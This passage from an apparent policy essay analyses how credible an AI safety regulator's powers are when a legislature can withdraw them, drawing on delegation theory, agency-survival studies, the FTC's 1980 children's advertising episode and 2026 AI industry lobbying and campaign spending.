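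A trustee lowers p in the developer's calculation because a change of government affects the trustee less. It may also raise q, because its officials have less reason to consult ministers before acting. Majone reports that the first head of Britain's National Rivers Authority allegedly resigned because a minister had pressed for lenient pollution limits on a textile firm near the minister's constituency. Such pressure lowers q without changing p.

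The choice of trustee also matters. The economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Trillas (2006) analysed delegation to regulators known to favour or oppose an industry, as a way to deal with governments that hold prices too low. By the same logic, a legislature that fears it will become too lenient towards AI companies would appoint someone stricter than itself and make that person hard to dismiss.

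Legislators do not seem to follow Majone's reasoning closely. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of EU law and found, to his surprise, that legislators generally attached more constraints to powers delegated for credibility than to those delegated for efficiency. Majone (2000) worried that the Commission was becoming too political to make credible promises, and wanted autonomous agencies to take over some of its work. The *Meroni* doctrine limits how much discretion an AI agency of this kind could have.

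### Moe's coalitions that expect to lose

Majone's legislature is trying to restrain its own later choices. In 1989 the political scientist Terry Moe described groups with a different motive. After winning a political fight, they want to protect their agency from the opponents who will eventually replace them. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on his chapter, they do this by writing detailed laws, hiring professionals who resist interference, limiting the number of political appointees and moving decisions into court-like procedures. They accept designs they would never choose on technical grounds.

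The motive to insulate a regulator should be strongest when a coalition has just enough votes to pass a law but expects to lose the next election. A coalition confident of staying in power would mostly be constraining itself. So a government that created an AI regulator shortly before a difficult election might insulate it heavily. In Britain, that protection could last only until the next government found time to repeal it. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which traces Swedish agencies from 1960 to 2014, argues that governments often reorganise agencies to remove the insulation their predecessors gave them.

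Opponents usually help design the agency too, because the winners need some of their votes. Moe thought opponents ask for structures that make an agency less effective, including rights to appeal and delay its decisions. In one of his cases, the US workplace safety agency, unions burdened the agency with rigid requirements to act because they feared later governments, while business groups obtained a fragmented structure that made action harder.

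These compromises can cancel the benefit of insulation. Suppose a better-protected AI regulator faces a yearly withdrawal risk of 2 per cent instead of 6, but its opponents win appeal rights that reduce the chance of a successful fine from 50 per cent to 40. The expected fine four years ahead falls from $39.0 million to $36.9 million, so the developer has less reason to fear the regulator even though the regulator is more likely to keep its powers.

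### Levy, Spiller and investment under weak commitment

Economists have studied weak commitment most closely in utilities, where governments are tempted to be too harsh. A telephone company has to bury its cables before it can earn anything from them, and it cannot dig them up and sell them elsewhere. Once the cables are in the ground, politicians can please voters by forcing prices below cost, and companies that expect this will not invest.

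Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many procedures could work, provided that something restrained arbitrary decisions. They concluded that long-term investment would not take place without that restraint. Some countries might need inflexible rules to achieve it, and in others public ownership might be the only option.

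Investment rose sharply after the British government privatised British Telecom (BT) in the 1980s, even though investors had no constitutional protection, the governing party controlled Parliament, and courts seldom overturned regulators' decisions. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*, attribute this partly to a run of Conservative election victories and partly to several weak restraints that supported one another. Many voters owned BT shares. BT's licence set the limits on its prices, and British courts had a strong tradition of enforcing contracts. If BT refused a change to its licence, other agencies had to examine the change. Ministers customarily published plans for major changes in advance, which slowed the changes and gave opponents time to organise.

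This is encouraging for a British AI regulator, since it suggests that a country without entrenchment can still make promises that companies believe. But BT wanted the government to keep its promise and could go to court if it did not. An AI developer may be glad if the legislature breaks its promise to enforce a safety rule. The people the rule protects may not know about the danger, and might not be able to sue the regulator for being too lenient.

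The telephone cases are therefore more direct evidence of how to make a regulator's promise of restraint believable than of how to make its threat of strict enforcement believable. An AI developer that must show its secrets to inspectors would value protection against leaks and political punishment, and a licence with fixed terms could provide it. For developers to believe a threat of strict enforcement, a legislature would need some other group that benefits from the enforcement and can defend it, such as insurers or rival developers that have already paid to comply.

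### Tucker's conditions for independence

In the arguments so far, a high chance of withdrawal is a defect. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has argued that legislatures should protect an agency from everyday politics only under demanding conditions. Legislators must have real trouble committing themselves to a goal, and they must be able to state that goal clearly. Society's preferences about the goal must be reasonably settled, and experts should have good reason to think the agency's tools will work. The agency should not make large choices about who gains and loses, or about society's values, and legislators must be able to oversee it.

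An AI safety regulator clearly meets the condition about commitment, but it would have difficulty meeting several of the others. People disagree about how much risk to accept for faster medical research or a stronger economy. Tests of dangerous capabilities are still developing. A halt could move billions of dollars from one company to another, and some politicians would see it as helping a foreign rival. Adequate oversight is also doubtful, because British select committees rarely examine most regulators.

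A narrower power might be justified on Tucker's terms. Parliament could require the regulator to halt any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and specify the evidence needed. Most voters probably agree on that goal. The Commons committee's proposal moves in this direction by leaving ministers to decide which risks society should accept. A power to halt models for damaging employment or spreading misinformation would be much harder to justify.

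His conditions also fit the legislature's calculation. If nearly everyone supports a goal, withdrawing the power is politically damaging, so K is high even without legal protection. If the country is split, any election may bring in a party that would gain a great deal from withdrawal. Legal protection would then have to withstand repeated attempts to withdraw the power, and it would lock in one side's view on a question that voters had not settled.

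The weakness in Tucker's approach is that society might settle its preferences only after a disaster. Many countries made their central banks independent after people had lived through high inflation and seen the harm it did. Waiting for similar agreement about AI may be too dangerous if the first serious accident is very large. This is a reason to give a regulator strong powers early, though not necessarily to make those powers hard to remove.

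### Whether a revocable regulator lasts longer

Majone himself warned that politicians can transfer their powers to an unelected body but "cannot transfer their own legitimacy". He thought this loss of legitimacy could be the biggest drawback of delegation. He proposed making regulators give reasons for their decisions, consult the public and face judicial review, while keeping them independent of politicians.

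Some defenders of revocability would let elected politicians take the powers back easily. An opposition party that can repeal the law after the next election has less reason to attack the whole institution. If it wins and keeps the law, the regulator can point to support from both sides. The Bank of England may have benefited this way, since successive governments have left its control of interest rates in place.

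For this to reduce p, the political cost of withdrawal must rise by more than the procedural cost falls. Take the earlier K of 95, and suppose 65 points are political and 30 procedural. If a simpler repeal procedure halves the procedural part to 15, extra legitimacy must raise the political part above 80 to make the regulator safer. That seems possible for a popular regulator with a record of good decisions, but unlikely in a regulator's first few years, when most voters may not have heard of it.

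The political damage from taking powers back also depends on whether voters notice, and few would notice an amendment that narrowed the regulator's remit to exempt three companies. Legitimacy therefore protects the regulator as an institution better than it protects any particular power. *Reversing delegation* (Thatcher et al., 2022) found that politicians who want to curb independent bodies have often preferred existing controls and non-compliance over taking powers back.

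Revocability is one way to keep a regulator close to public opinion, but Stephenson argues in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy* that moderate insulation from elected leaders can also make an agency more responsive to majorities. Elected leaders are usually somewhat to one side of the majority, and each change of leader moves policy to the other side. An agency that doesn't follow every swing can stay closer to the majority. Smaller swings would also make the rules easier to predict for a developer planning four years ahead.

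### Correcting rules as AI changes

If a legislature could not change outdated rules, a regulator could make safety worse by strictly enforcing a useless test and diverting money from useful ones. This is perhaps the strongest practical reason to keep the regulator's powers revocable.

In *Supermajority voting rules*, Bo studies policies where surprises arrive after companies and workers have formed their expectations. A government needs to commit itself, but also needs room to respond. He shows that a committee with a well-chosen supermajority rule can partly achieve both. A large shock, such as the discovery that a test misses a dangerous capability, could persuade most members to change the rule, while a complaint from one company could not. This works only if members disagree enough in ordinary times, which a single party could prevent by appointing all of them.

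Kydland and Prescott's argument also allows for some flexibility, because a rule can specify in advance how policy will change when circumstances do. For instance, a law could require the regulator to cover the developers of the ten most capable models each year, so that nobody would have to amend a computing threshold as chips improved. But lawmakers can write such a rule only for changes they can foresee, and AI has produced many changes they did not foresee.

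The effect on the developer depends on which changes it expects. Suppose there is a 6 per cent chance each year that legislators make a major change to the law, but half of those changes would replace a bad test with a better one and leave negligent developers liable. Only the other half would let a negligent developer escape, so its yearly chance of escape is 3 per cent, p over four years is about 11.5 per cent, and it complies. A legislature can therefore change its rules fairly often without losing credibility, if developers learn that the changes will not protect those who ignored the purpose of the old rules.

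*Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* (2010) argues that some countries can be better than others at both keeping policies and adapting them, contrary to the common view that a country has to give up one to get the other. If parties expect to deal with each other for many years, they have a reason to agree on necessary corrections instead of exploiting each one for advantage. Such cooperation would suit AI regulation, but a legislature cannot create the trust it requires just by drafting a law.

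### Entrenching a captured regulator

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. An AI regulator could be vulnerable because it needs staff with rare skills, and many of those people will have worked for frontier developers or hope to do so. It may also rely on these developers for information about their models.

Capture lowers q. If officials are so friendly to developers that the chance of a fine falls from 50 to 10 per cent, the expected fine is at most $10 million, far below the $40 million cost of safety, so the developer does not comply even if p is zero. Entrenchment would not help, and it would prevent the legislature from abolishing the regulator and starting again. Majone's strict trustee is therefore risky unless the legislature can be fairly sure of choosing well.

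The option to withdraw powers is a remedy for regulatory capture only if legislators use it against a captured regulator. The companies that benefit from weak enforcement would lobby to keep that regulator, and the voters who would gain from a replacement may not realise that anything is wrong. If the same companies have also captured the legislature, it is more likely to withdraw powers from a strict regulator than from a friendly one.

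Whether a legislature should be able to take powers back depends partly on whether developers find it easier to influence the regulator or the legislature. A regulator with a few hundred staff works with the companies every week and may come to see problems as they do. Legislators face elections and press attention, but most of them cannot judge a technical claim about model safety and have many other subjects to deal with. A legislature can reduce the risk of developers' influence by entrenching the duty to have a regulator and its basic powers, while keeping the power to replace the people who run it for misconduct or persistent failure to act. But a government that wanted weaker enforcement could accuse a strict official of either, so someone outside the government would have to judge the accusation.

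## What the record of other regulators shows

A developer can look at what has happened to other regulators to estimate p, the chance of withdrawal. Little systematic evidence exists on how often legislatures remove a single power, such as the power to halt a product. But political scientists and economists have studied how long agencies survive, whether regulators defy politicians who could weaken them, and whether companies and investors behave differently when a regulator has more protection.

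### How often agencies end

Government agencies close more often than political scientists long thought. Herbert Kaufman reported in 1976 that only 27 of the 421 US agencies he examined had ended, but his sample left out any agency that began after 1923 and closed before 1973, so it missed many short-lived ones.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the US government's official manual to trace agencies that began between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory and research bodies. By the end of 1997, 251 of these 426 agencies had ended. Lewis gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. His data cover a combined 6,550 years of agency life, so about 3.8 per cent of agencies ended in an average year. At that rate, an agency has about a one in seven chance of ending within four years. That is below one in five,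 and the developer in the earlier example kept spending on safety as long as p stayed below that level.

Lewis also estimated how an agency's circumstances changed its risk of ending in a given year.

| Circumstance | Risk of ending in a given year |
|---|---|
| The president comes from a different party than when the agency began | About 67 per cent higher |
| One party holds both the presidency and Congress | About twice as high |
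| Control of both has passed from one party to the other since the agency began | More than three times as high |
| The country is at war | About two and a half times as high |
| Congress created the agency by statute | About half as high as for agencies the executive created |

A statute seems to protect an agency, probably because closing it requires an Act of Congress and because it has had a chance to win supporters on congressional committees. But these results come from agencies of every kind, and Lewis had to assume that each party opposes the agencies the other created. An election might do much less harm to an AI regulator that both parties supported.

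*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) found that agencies insulated from presidential control tended to last longer. Insulation may not be the only cause, since Congress may choose to insulate agencies that already have strong supporters. Limits on dismissal have also become much weaker since *Trump v. Slaughter*.

The closest British comparison to the AI Security Institute is probably the executive agency, a semi-separate unit that carries out part of a department's work. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had set up, especially those that had attracted a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to be closed than those that met them, and the replacements performed no better. Agencies that depended less on the government's budget were somewhat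 safer. The government funds the institute and the press covers it heavily, so good work alone may not protect it from a minister who wants to start something new.

### Closing an agency and removing its powers

An agency's powers often continue after it closes. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the commission's remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. The National Biological Service ended around the same time, but most of its staff and work moved to the US Geological Survey. The Bureau of Mines, by contrast, lost most of its functions along with its staff. According to Lewis, the federal government rarely gives up an activity once a law provides for it. The figure of 3.8 per cent a year therefore probably overstates how often powers disappear with their agencies.

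Lewis's count of ended agencies misses powers that an agency loses while it survives. In 1980 Congress removed much of the Interstate Commerce Commission's control over rail and road freight prices, but the commission lasted another 15 years. Lewis counts an agency as ended only if it vanished with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. By that test, America's AI Safety Institute did not end in 2025, because its name and mission changed but its location did not.

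Greasley and Hanretty (2016) also distinguish between ending an agency and ending a policy, in their work on agencies in parliamentary systems. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell came closer to measuring how policies end in a 2010 article that followed US federal domestic programmes from 1971 to 2003. They found that Congress was more likely to cut or end a programme as its party make-up moved away from that of the Congress that created the programme. However, most of these programmes gave money to recipients who would defend them. A power to halt AI models might have no such defenders, which could make it easier to remove than a grant.

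Legislatures are also likely to narrow a regulator's powers more often than they abolish the regulator. Carpenter and Lewis argue in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that politicians hesitate to close an agency because they cannot easily undo the decision and would have to pay to build a replacement. An AI regulator's testers would be especially hard to rehire once they had left for the industry. If the legislature takes away only one power, the staff stay and a later legislature can give the power back.

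### Legal protection on paper

A regulator may keep its powers for decades and still do whatever ministers want. To find out how common this is, researchers first need to measure how much legal protection regulators have. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, built an index from 0 to 1 with five equally weighted parts. Gilardi applied it to 106 cases in 17 Western European countries, using questionnaires that officials at the regulators filled in.

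| Part of the index | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Head of the agency | A single term of more than eight years, with no possibility of dismissal |
| Board members | The same |
| Relations with government and parliament | A statement of independence in law, no duty to report, and no body except a court that can overturn decisions |
| Money and organisation | Fees from industry, and control over the agency's own budget and staff |
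| Regulatory powers | No need to share them with another body |

The average independence score was 0.41 and the highest was 0.83. About a fifth of the cases scored zero because a ministry did the regulating itself. Regulators of telecommunications and electricity scored about twice as high on average as those for medicines, food safety and the environment. Gilardi argues this is because governments need to reassure investors in utilities, and feel less of this pressure when they are protecting consumers. An AI safety regulator would belong with the food and medicines regulators, so a government might give it weaker protection than an energy regulator gets. This is only a tendency, since Sweden's medicines regulator scored 0.69, well above Spain's electricity regulator at 0.44.

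Gilardi also found that regulators had less legal protection in countries with many veto players. This suggests that governments whose successors can easily change the law try to compensate by giving regulators more independence. Research on central banks suggests instead that delegation needs veto players to be credible, and Gilardi admits that he cannot explain the difference.

The equal weights in the index are a weakness. If a commission's leaders lost their for-cause protection, as the FTC's did in June 2026, its score would fall by only about 0.04, although the president would have gained control of it. Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, criticised indices like this one and used data on 175 agencies to derive weights from how the legal rules occur together. They dropped four of Gilardi's items, including who appoints the head, because these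 did not fit with the rest or had no clear order from less to more independent.

Gilardi is open about a larger limit, which is that nothing in the study shows whether legal independence produces credibility.

### Whether regulators use their independence

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free*, tested whether legal protection leads to actual independence. They could not observe conversations between ministers and regulators, so they collected data on the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 European agencies. They treated an agency as less independent if its chief executives served short terms or tended to leave within six months of a change of government.

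In one example, Portugal's government declined to reappoint Abel Mateus as chair of the country's competition authority after he quarrelled with ministers over tough action against formerly state-owned utilities. Such cases were not the norm. On average, only 9 per cent of changes of government were followed by the arrival of a new chief executive within six months.

Agencies with more legal protection were more independent in practice, but the effect was modest. A large improvement in legal protection (one standard deviation) raised actual independence by about 0.2, on a scale where agencies typically differed from the average by 0.8. The strength of a country's rule of law mattered much more. Hanretty and Koop calculated that for Greece's financial regulator to become as independent as Germany's, Greece would need to become as law-abiding as Norway and give the regulator some of the strongest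 legal protection in Europe.

Their result on veto players is the nearest thing in this research to a measure of revocability. Each additional veto player raised actual independence by up to 0.2, about as much as the large improvement in legal protection. So regulators seem to act somewhat less independently where politicians can punish them more easily. Britain has few veto players but a strong rule of law, which may help explain why its regulators are both easy to abolish and fairly independent.

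These results are fragile. The correlation between legal and actual independence was only 0.03 before adjustment for differences between countries. This could be because countries with weaker courts write stronger protections into their laws, but it still means the finding depends heavily on the statistical model. The finding also weakened when Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government. Tenure is also an imperfect measure of independence, because a chief executive who always obeys ministers may keep the job for years.

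Martino Maggetti's 2007 comparison of a small set of agencies in ten Western European countries was less encouraging, finding that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Agencies were more independent if they were older, belonged to European networks of regulators, or worked in countries with many veto players. They were also more independent of politicians in countries where government and business work closely together, but Maggetti suggested that an agency that depends less on politicians may depend more on the companies it regulates. Hanretty and Koop could not confirm the effect of age. If Maggetti is right about age, an AI regulator would be least independent in its first years, when developers are forming their expectations.

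### Controls that politicians seldom use

European politicians kept many formal controls over the independent regulators they created. Thatcher (2005), in *The third force*, found that politicians in four countries rarely used these controls. His earlier paper, *Regulation after delegation*, reported that regulators were considerably insulated from party politics and that their leaders had fairly secure tenure.

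Thatcher offers two explanations. Politicians may have accepted the regulators' autonomy because interfering would have hurt them more than it helped. Or they may have had other ways to get what they wanted, so they did not need the formal controls. A regulator can also give in before politicians act. Suppose officials expect ministers to cut the regulator's budget if it halts a model from the country's largest AI company, so they approve the model with a few conditions. The ministers never cut the budget, and a researcher looking for interference finds none.

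To tell autonomy from obedience, a researcher can check whether a regulator's decisions change when politicians' views change, even if the politicians take no action. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran did this in 1983 for the FTC, which had just lost part of its power to make rules.

### Children's advertising and the Federal Trade Commission

In the early 1970s, Congress wanted the FTC to do more. Critics had called the agency timid, and a 1975 act confirmed its power to make industry-wide rules against unfair or deceptive practices. In 1977 President Carter made Michael Pertschuk its chair. Pertschuk had led the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversaw the FTC, so he knew what the committee had wanted from it.

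That year two campaign groups, Action for Children's Television and the Center for Science in the Public Interest, asked the FTC to act on advertisements for sugary food. In April 1978 the commission proposed banning all television advertising to audiences with many children too young to understand what an advertisement is for. For audiences with many slightly older children, the proposal would have banned advertisements for the sugary foods most likely to damage their teeth and required companies advertising other sugary foods to pay for health messages.

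Broadcasters, advertisers, toy companies and cereal makers all stood to lose money. They went to court, and a judge ordered Pertschuk to stay out of the case because his public remarks suggested that he had already made up his mind. An appeal court reversed the order in December 1979, but by then Pertschuk had withdrawn. The companies also lobbied Congress. The FTC was working on rules for funeral directors and used-car dealers and had been looking into insurers, and those industries also wanted Congress to restrain it. The *Washington Post* helped the companies with an editorial saying that the proposal would turn the FTC into a "national nanny".

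In spring 1980 Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, and the agency briefly closed. At the end of May Carter signed the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act. The Act barred the FTC from using unfairness as the basis for its proposed children's advertising rule, and suspended its power to base new advertising rules on unfairness. The FTC could still have tried to show that the advertisements were deceptive, but it dropped the proposal in 1981. The statute still bars the FTC from adopting a similar rule based on unfairness.

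The same Act gave Congress a legislative veto over future FTC rules. Congress used it in 1982 to block a rule that would have required used-car dealers to tell buyers about defects they knew of. The courts struck down the veto the following year, after *Chadha*. The FTC could then have adopted the same rule again, but the version it issued in 1984 left out that requirement.

The law protected the FTC's commissioners from dismissal without cause, but this did not stop Congress from narrowing the commission's powers. The commission kept its name, its staff and most of its authority, so a study of agency closures would count it as having survived. In the years that followed, it made few new industry-wide rules. Fear of Congress may be one reason, but James Miller, whom President Reagan chose as chair in 1981, disliked such rules anyway.

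Weingast and Moran argued that the FTC had started its ambitious projects because the senators who oversaw it wanted them. Several of those senators then left the subcommittee responsible for the agency, and more conservative ones took over while the projects were still under way. Many people had instead seen the 1980 Act as a sign that Congress had lost patience with an agency it could not control. To test their argument, Weingast and Moran compared the kinds of cases the FTC brought in the 1960s and 1970s with the subcommittee members' voting records. The mix of cases shifted with the members' views, although Congress had not passed laws requiring it to.

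A regulator that yielded in advance would behave this way, but other explanations fit too. Growing public support for consumer protection could have influenced both the senators and the FTC. Terry Moe objected in 1987 that Weingast and Moran had paid too little attention to presidents, the courts and the agency's own staff. The children's advertising case also fits the theory poorly, because the FTC pressed on for some time after its overseers had changed. An agency that tracked its committee closely would have retreated sooner and might have kept its power.

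The FTC's history is fairly discouraging for an AI regulator. Congress gave the commission a stronger rule-making power in 1975 and cut it back five years later, soon after the commission tried to use it against large companies. A developer that had estimated the risk of such a withdrawal from how often federal agencies survive would have underestimated it, because Congress was responding to enforcement. The risk is highest when the regulator is about to impose a large cost, and those are the cases that matter to a developer deciding whether to comply.

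### Utility investment and British inflation expectations

The evidence that protection changes how companies and investors behave comes mainly from utilities and central banks. Carlo Cambini and Laura Rondi found that publicly traded European utilities invested more in the 1990s and early 2000s when an independent agency regulated them. European governments often created these agencies while privatising companies and opening markets to competition, so it is hard to know how much of the extra investment the agencies caused.

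Gilardi cites a related finding by Witold Henisz that countries invest more in infrastructure if their institutions make policy harder to change. This is closer to a test of revocability, because it concerns how easily politicians can go back on their promises rather than how the regulator is protected. But such countries may also attract investment for other reasons, including better courts and less corruption.

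The Bank of England offers a sharper test, because government bond prices show each day how much inflation investors expect. Britain sells ordinary bonds, which pay fixed amounts, and index-linked bonds, whose payments rise with retail prices. The difference between their yields is roughly the inflation investors expect, plus some compensation for the risk that they are wrong.

On 6 May 1997, five days after Labour won the general election, the chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. Expected long-run inflation fell by about half a percentage point over the next few weeks. Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson later found that before 1997, surprising figures on growth or prices changed the inflation rate that investors expected many years ahead. After the Bank gained control of interest rates, such figures had little effect in Britain,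 although they continued to move long-term expectations in the United States.

The Bank therefore gained credibility even though Parliament could still take its powers back. But inflation expectations may have fallen partly because the announcement reassured investors about the new government. Some had worried that Labour would tolerate higher inflation, and the chancellor showed that he did not intend to by giving up control of interest rates in his first week. A government already known for being strict on inflation might have gained less from the same reform.

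The wider evidence is also less clear than the British case. Hanretty and Koop describe studies of whether independence improves policy outcomes as inconclusive. Most of those studies are about central banks.

### No inflation rate for AI safety

An AI regulator would struggle to earn trust the way the Bank of England did. The Bank had a numerical inflation target, and anyone could check the monthly figures against it. Serious AI accidents may be too rare for such a check. Suppose a regulator halves the yearly chance of a disaster, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The chance of ten years without a disaster would rise only from about 90 per cent to about 95 per cent. Voters would therefore learn almost nothing from ten such years about whether the regulator had worked, and its opponents could say that the danger had never existed.

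A regulator could publish other measures, such as the number of dangerous capabilities its testers found before release, or how much developers spend on safety. These would be better than nothing, but a high number of findings could mean either good testing or careless developers, and companies could partly choose what to count as safety spending. If insurers sold cover against large AI accidents, the price might eventually serve as a measure, as bond yields do, although insurers would have few past losses to base it on.

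Bond investors also penalize a government that breaks its commitments. If ministers announced that they were taking back control of interest rates, investors would probably demand higher yields the same day, and the Treasury would have to pay more to borrow. If ministers announced that they were ending an AI regulator's halting power, the share prices of AI companies might rise. The legislature's loss K from withdrawing powers is large and immediate in the Bank's case, but for an AI regulator it may be close to zero until something goes wrong.

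Like an AI safety regulator, European energy and telecoms regulators deal with a few large companies, some of them former monopolies. The studies of those regulators suggest that a regulator can stay independent in this situation. But an AI developer can delay a model's release in a country whose rules it dislikes, and it has less reason than a utility to want an independent regulator.

The FTC in 1980 is a closer match, because it tried to impose large costs on profitable companies for the benefit of people who were not organised to defend it. But this is a single case from more than 45 years ago, and television advertising did not threaten anyone's life. Voters frightened of AI might defend a regulator more strongly than parents defended the FTC. However, a new AI regulator would lack the FTC's 65-year history and its undisputed powers over most of the economy.

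## How pressure from AI developers reaches the regulator's powers

Broadcasters and cereal makers persuaded Congress to narrow the Federal Trade Commission's powers in 1980, after the agency threatened their revenue. AI developers in Britain and the United States are acting earlier, by lobbying legislators, funding candidates and proposing changes to bills before any AI regulator has a statutory power to halt a model. Their pressure can raise p, the chance that a legislature withdraws a power, or lower q, the chance that the regulator uses it. It can also stop the legislature from granting the power.

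### Research on capture in AI policy

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues made an early attempt to list the ways AI companies influence policy. They count influence as regulatory capture only if it produces a policy that harms the public interest. Wei held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people from American universities, think tanks and congressional offices. None of the interviewees worked for a company that built general-purpose models. Wei showed each of them a list of possible routes of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

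| Route of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda (which problems and solutions officials consider) | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
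| Flooding officials with information | 1 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak regulation or none. Only three discussed the classic theory of capture, in which established companies want strict rules to keep out competitors.

These counts show what a small group of experts thought was important, and some are already out of date. Experts named donations in only four interviews, about 18 months before the industry launched its first large political fund. Nobody suggested that companies were trying to change the structure of regulation, such as which bodies regulate, but within months a developer asked California to drop a planned AI regulator.

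*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Most often, companies shaped the public story about AI, or they broke existing laws or interpreted them in contentious ways. Birhane and colleagues want the public to treat capture as an emergency, but they say their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs. Their count depends on what journalists chose to report, and 75 of the articles came from Reuters.

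### Lobbyists and campaign money

AI companies' spending on federal lobbying has grown quickly from a low base. Between July and September 2026, Nvidia, which makes chips for training AI models, reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Each was a company record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures total $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, gives about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods.

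Including the first-half figures from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Anthropic's spending on lobbying had reached $5.64 million by the end of September and OpenAI's had reached $3.75 million. Older technology companies spend similar amounts or more. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, and Google has regularly spent more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

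Lobbying disclosures list the subjects a company raised, but not what it wanted. OpenAI reported contacts about cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models and about safety oversight, but it could have been asking for a stronger regulator or a weaker one. The totals therefore can't show whether lobbying makes a legislature more likely to take powers back.

Campaign spending is larger, and its purpose is clearer because the industry has split into two camps. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* with fundraising totals from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

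| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Main backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei |
| Raised, as reported before the election | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
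| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. An Intercept analysis, reported in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending on contested general elections. Some of Leading the Future's riskier bets failed, including the more than $4 million its network spent on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in heavily Republican South Carolina.

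Leading the Future's best-known victory came in June, when Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. The group spent $8 million against him, though Public First spent $15 million to support him. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who also wrote state AI laws, won their seats with Public First's help.

The money may matter more as a warning. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, argues in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* that the fund wanted to intimidate legislators into avoiding AI safety altogether. If a legislator drops a bill for fear of being targeted as Bores was, the fund has had an effect without spending anything in that district. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and it would be hard to distinguish a legislator who was afraid from one who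 had lost interest.

Voters' opinions run against the developers' pressure. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. In exit polling cited by the Daily Caller, 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote. But HR NEWS reported days before the election that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. These last two findings may differ because voters were asked different questions, and concern about data centres often has more to do with electricity bills than with dangerous models. Voters' anger still raises K, the political cost of withdrawing a safety power, if they notice the withdrawal.

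### Falling behind China and leaving the country

Companies and their allies often argue that strict rules will let China take the lead in AI or will drive companies abroad. This argument raises G, the legislature's expected gain from withdrawing a power. Several of the experts Wei interviewed had heard versions of it from companies. Politicians use it too. Erin Houchin, a Republican who supported a House bill to override state AI laws, warned against regulating the country "into falling behind China", as MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports.

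It is hard to tell whether politicians got this argument from companies or already believed it. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah and former Google employee, proposed a bill requiring AI companies to be more open about safety. The White House sent a one-line memo calling the bill unfixable and contrary to its AI agenda, and the bill never reached a vote, according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). The administration clearly helped stop the bill, but NPR gives no evidence that a company asked it to.

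Rules impose costs, and a country that loses its leading companies also loses influence over how they behave. But the published estimates of these costs are weak. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, says that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

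Threats to leave a large market are not very believable. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. A developer can more easily delay or withhold a product. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a new model that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. Britain is more exposed to this pressure than the EU or the United States, because a developer loses less revenue by launching there late.

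### Access, information and staff

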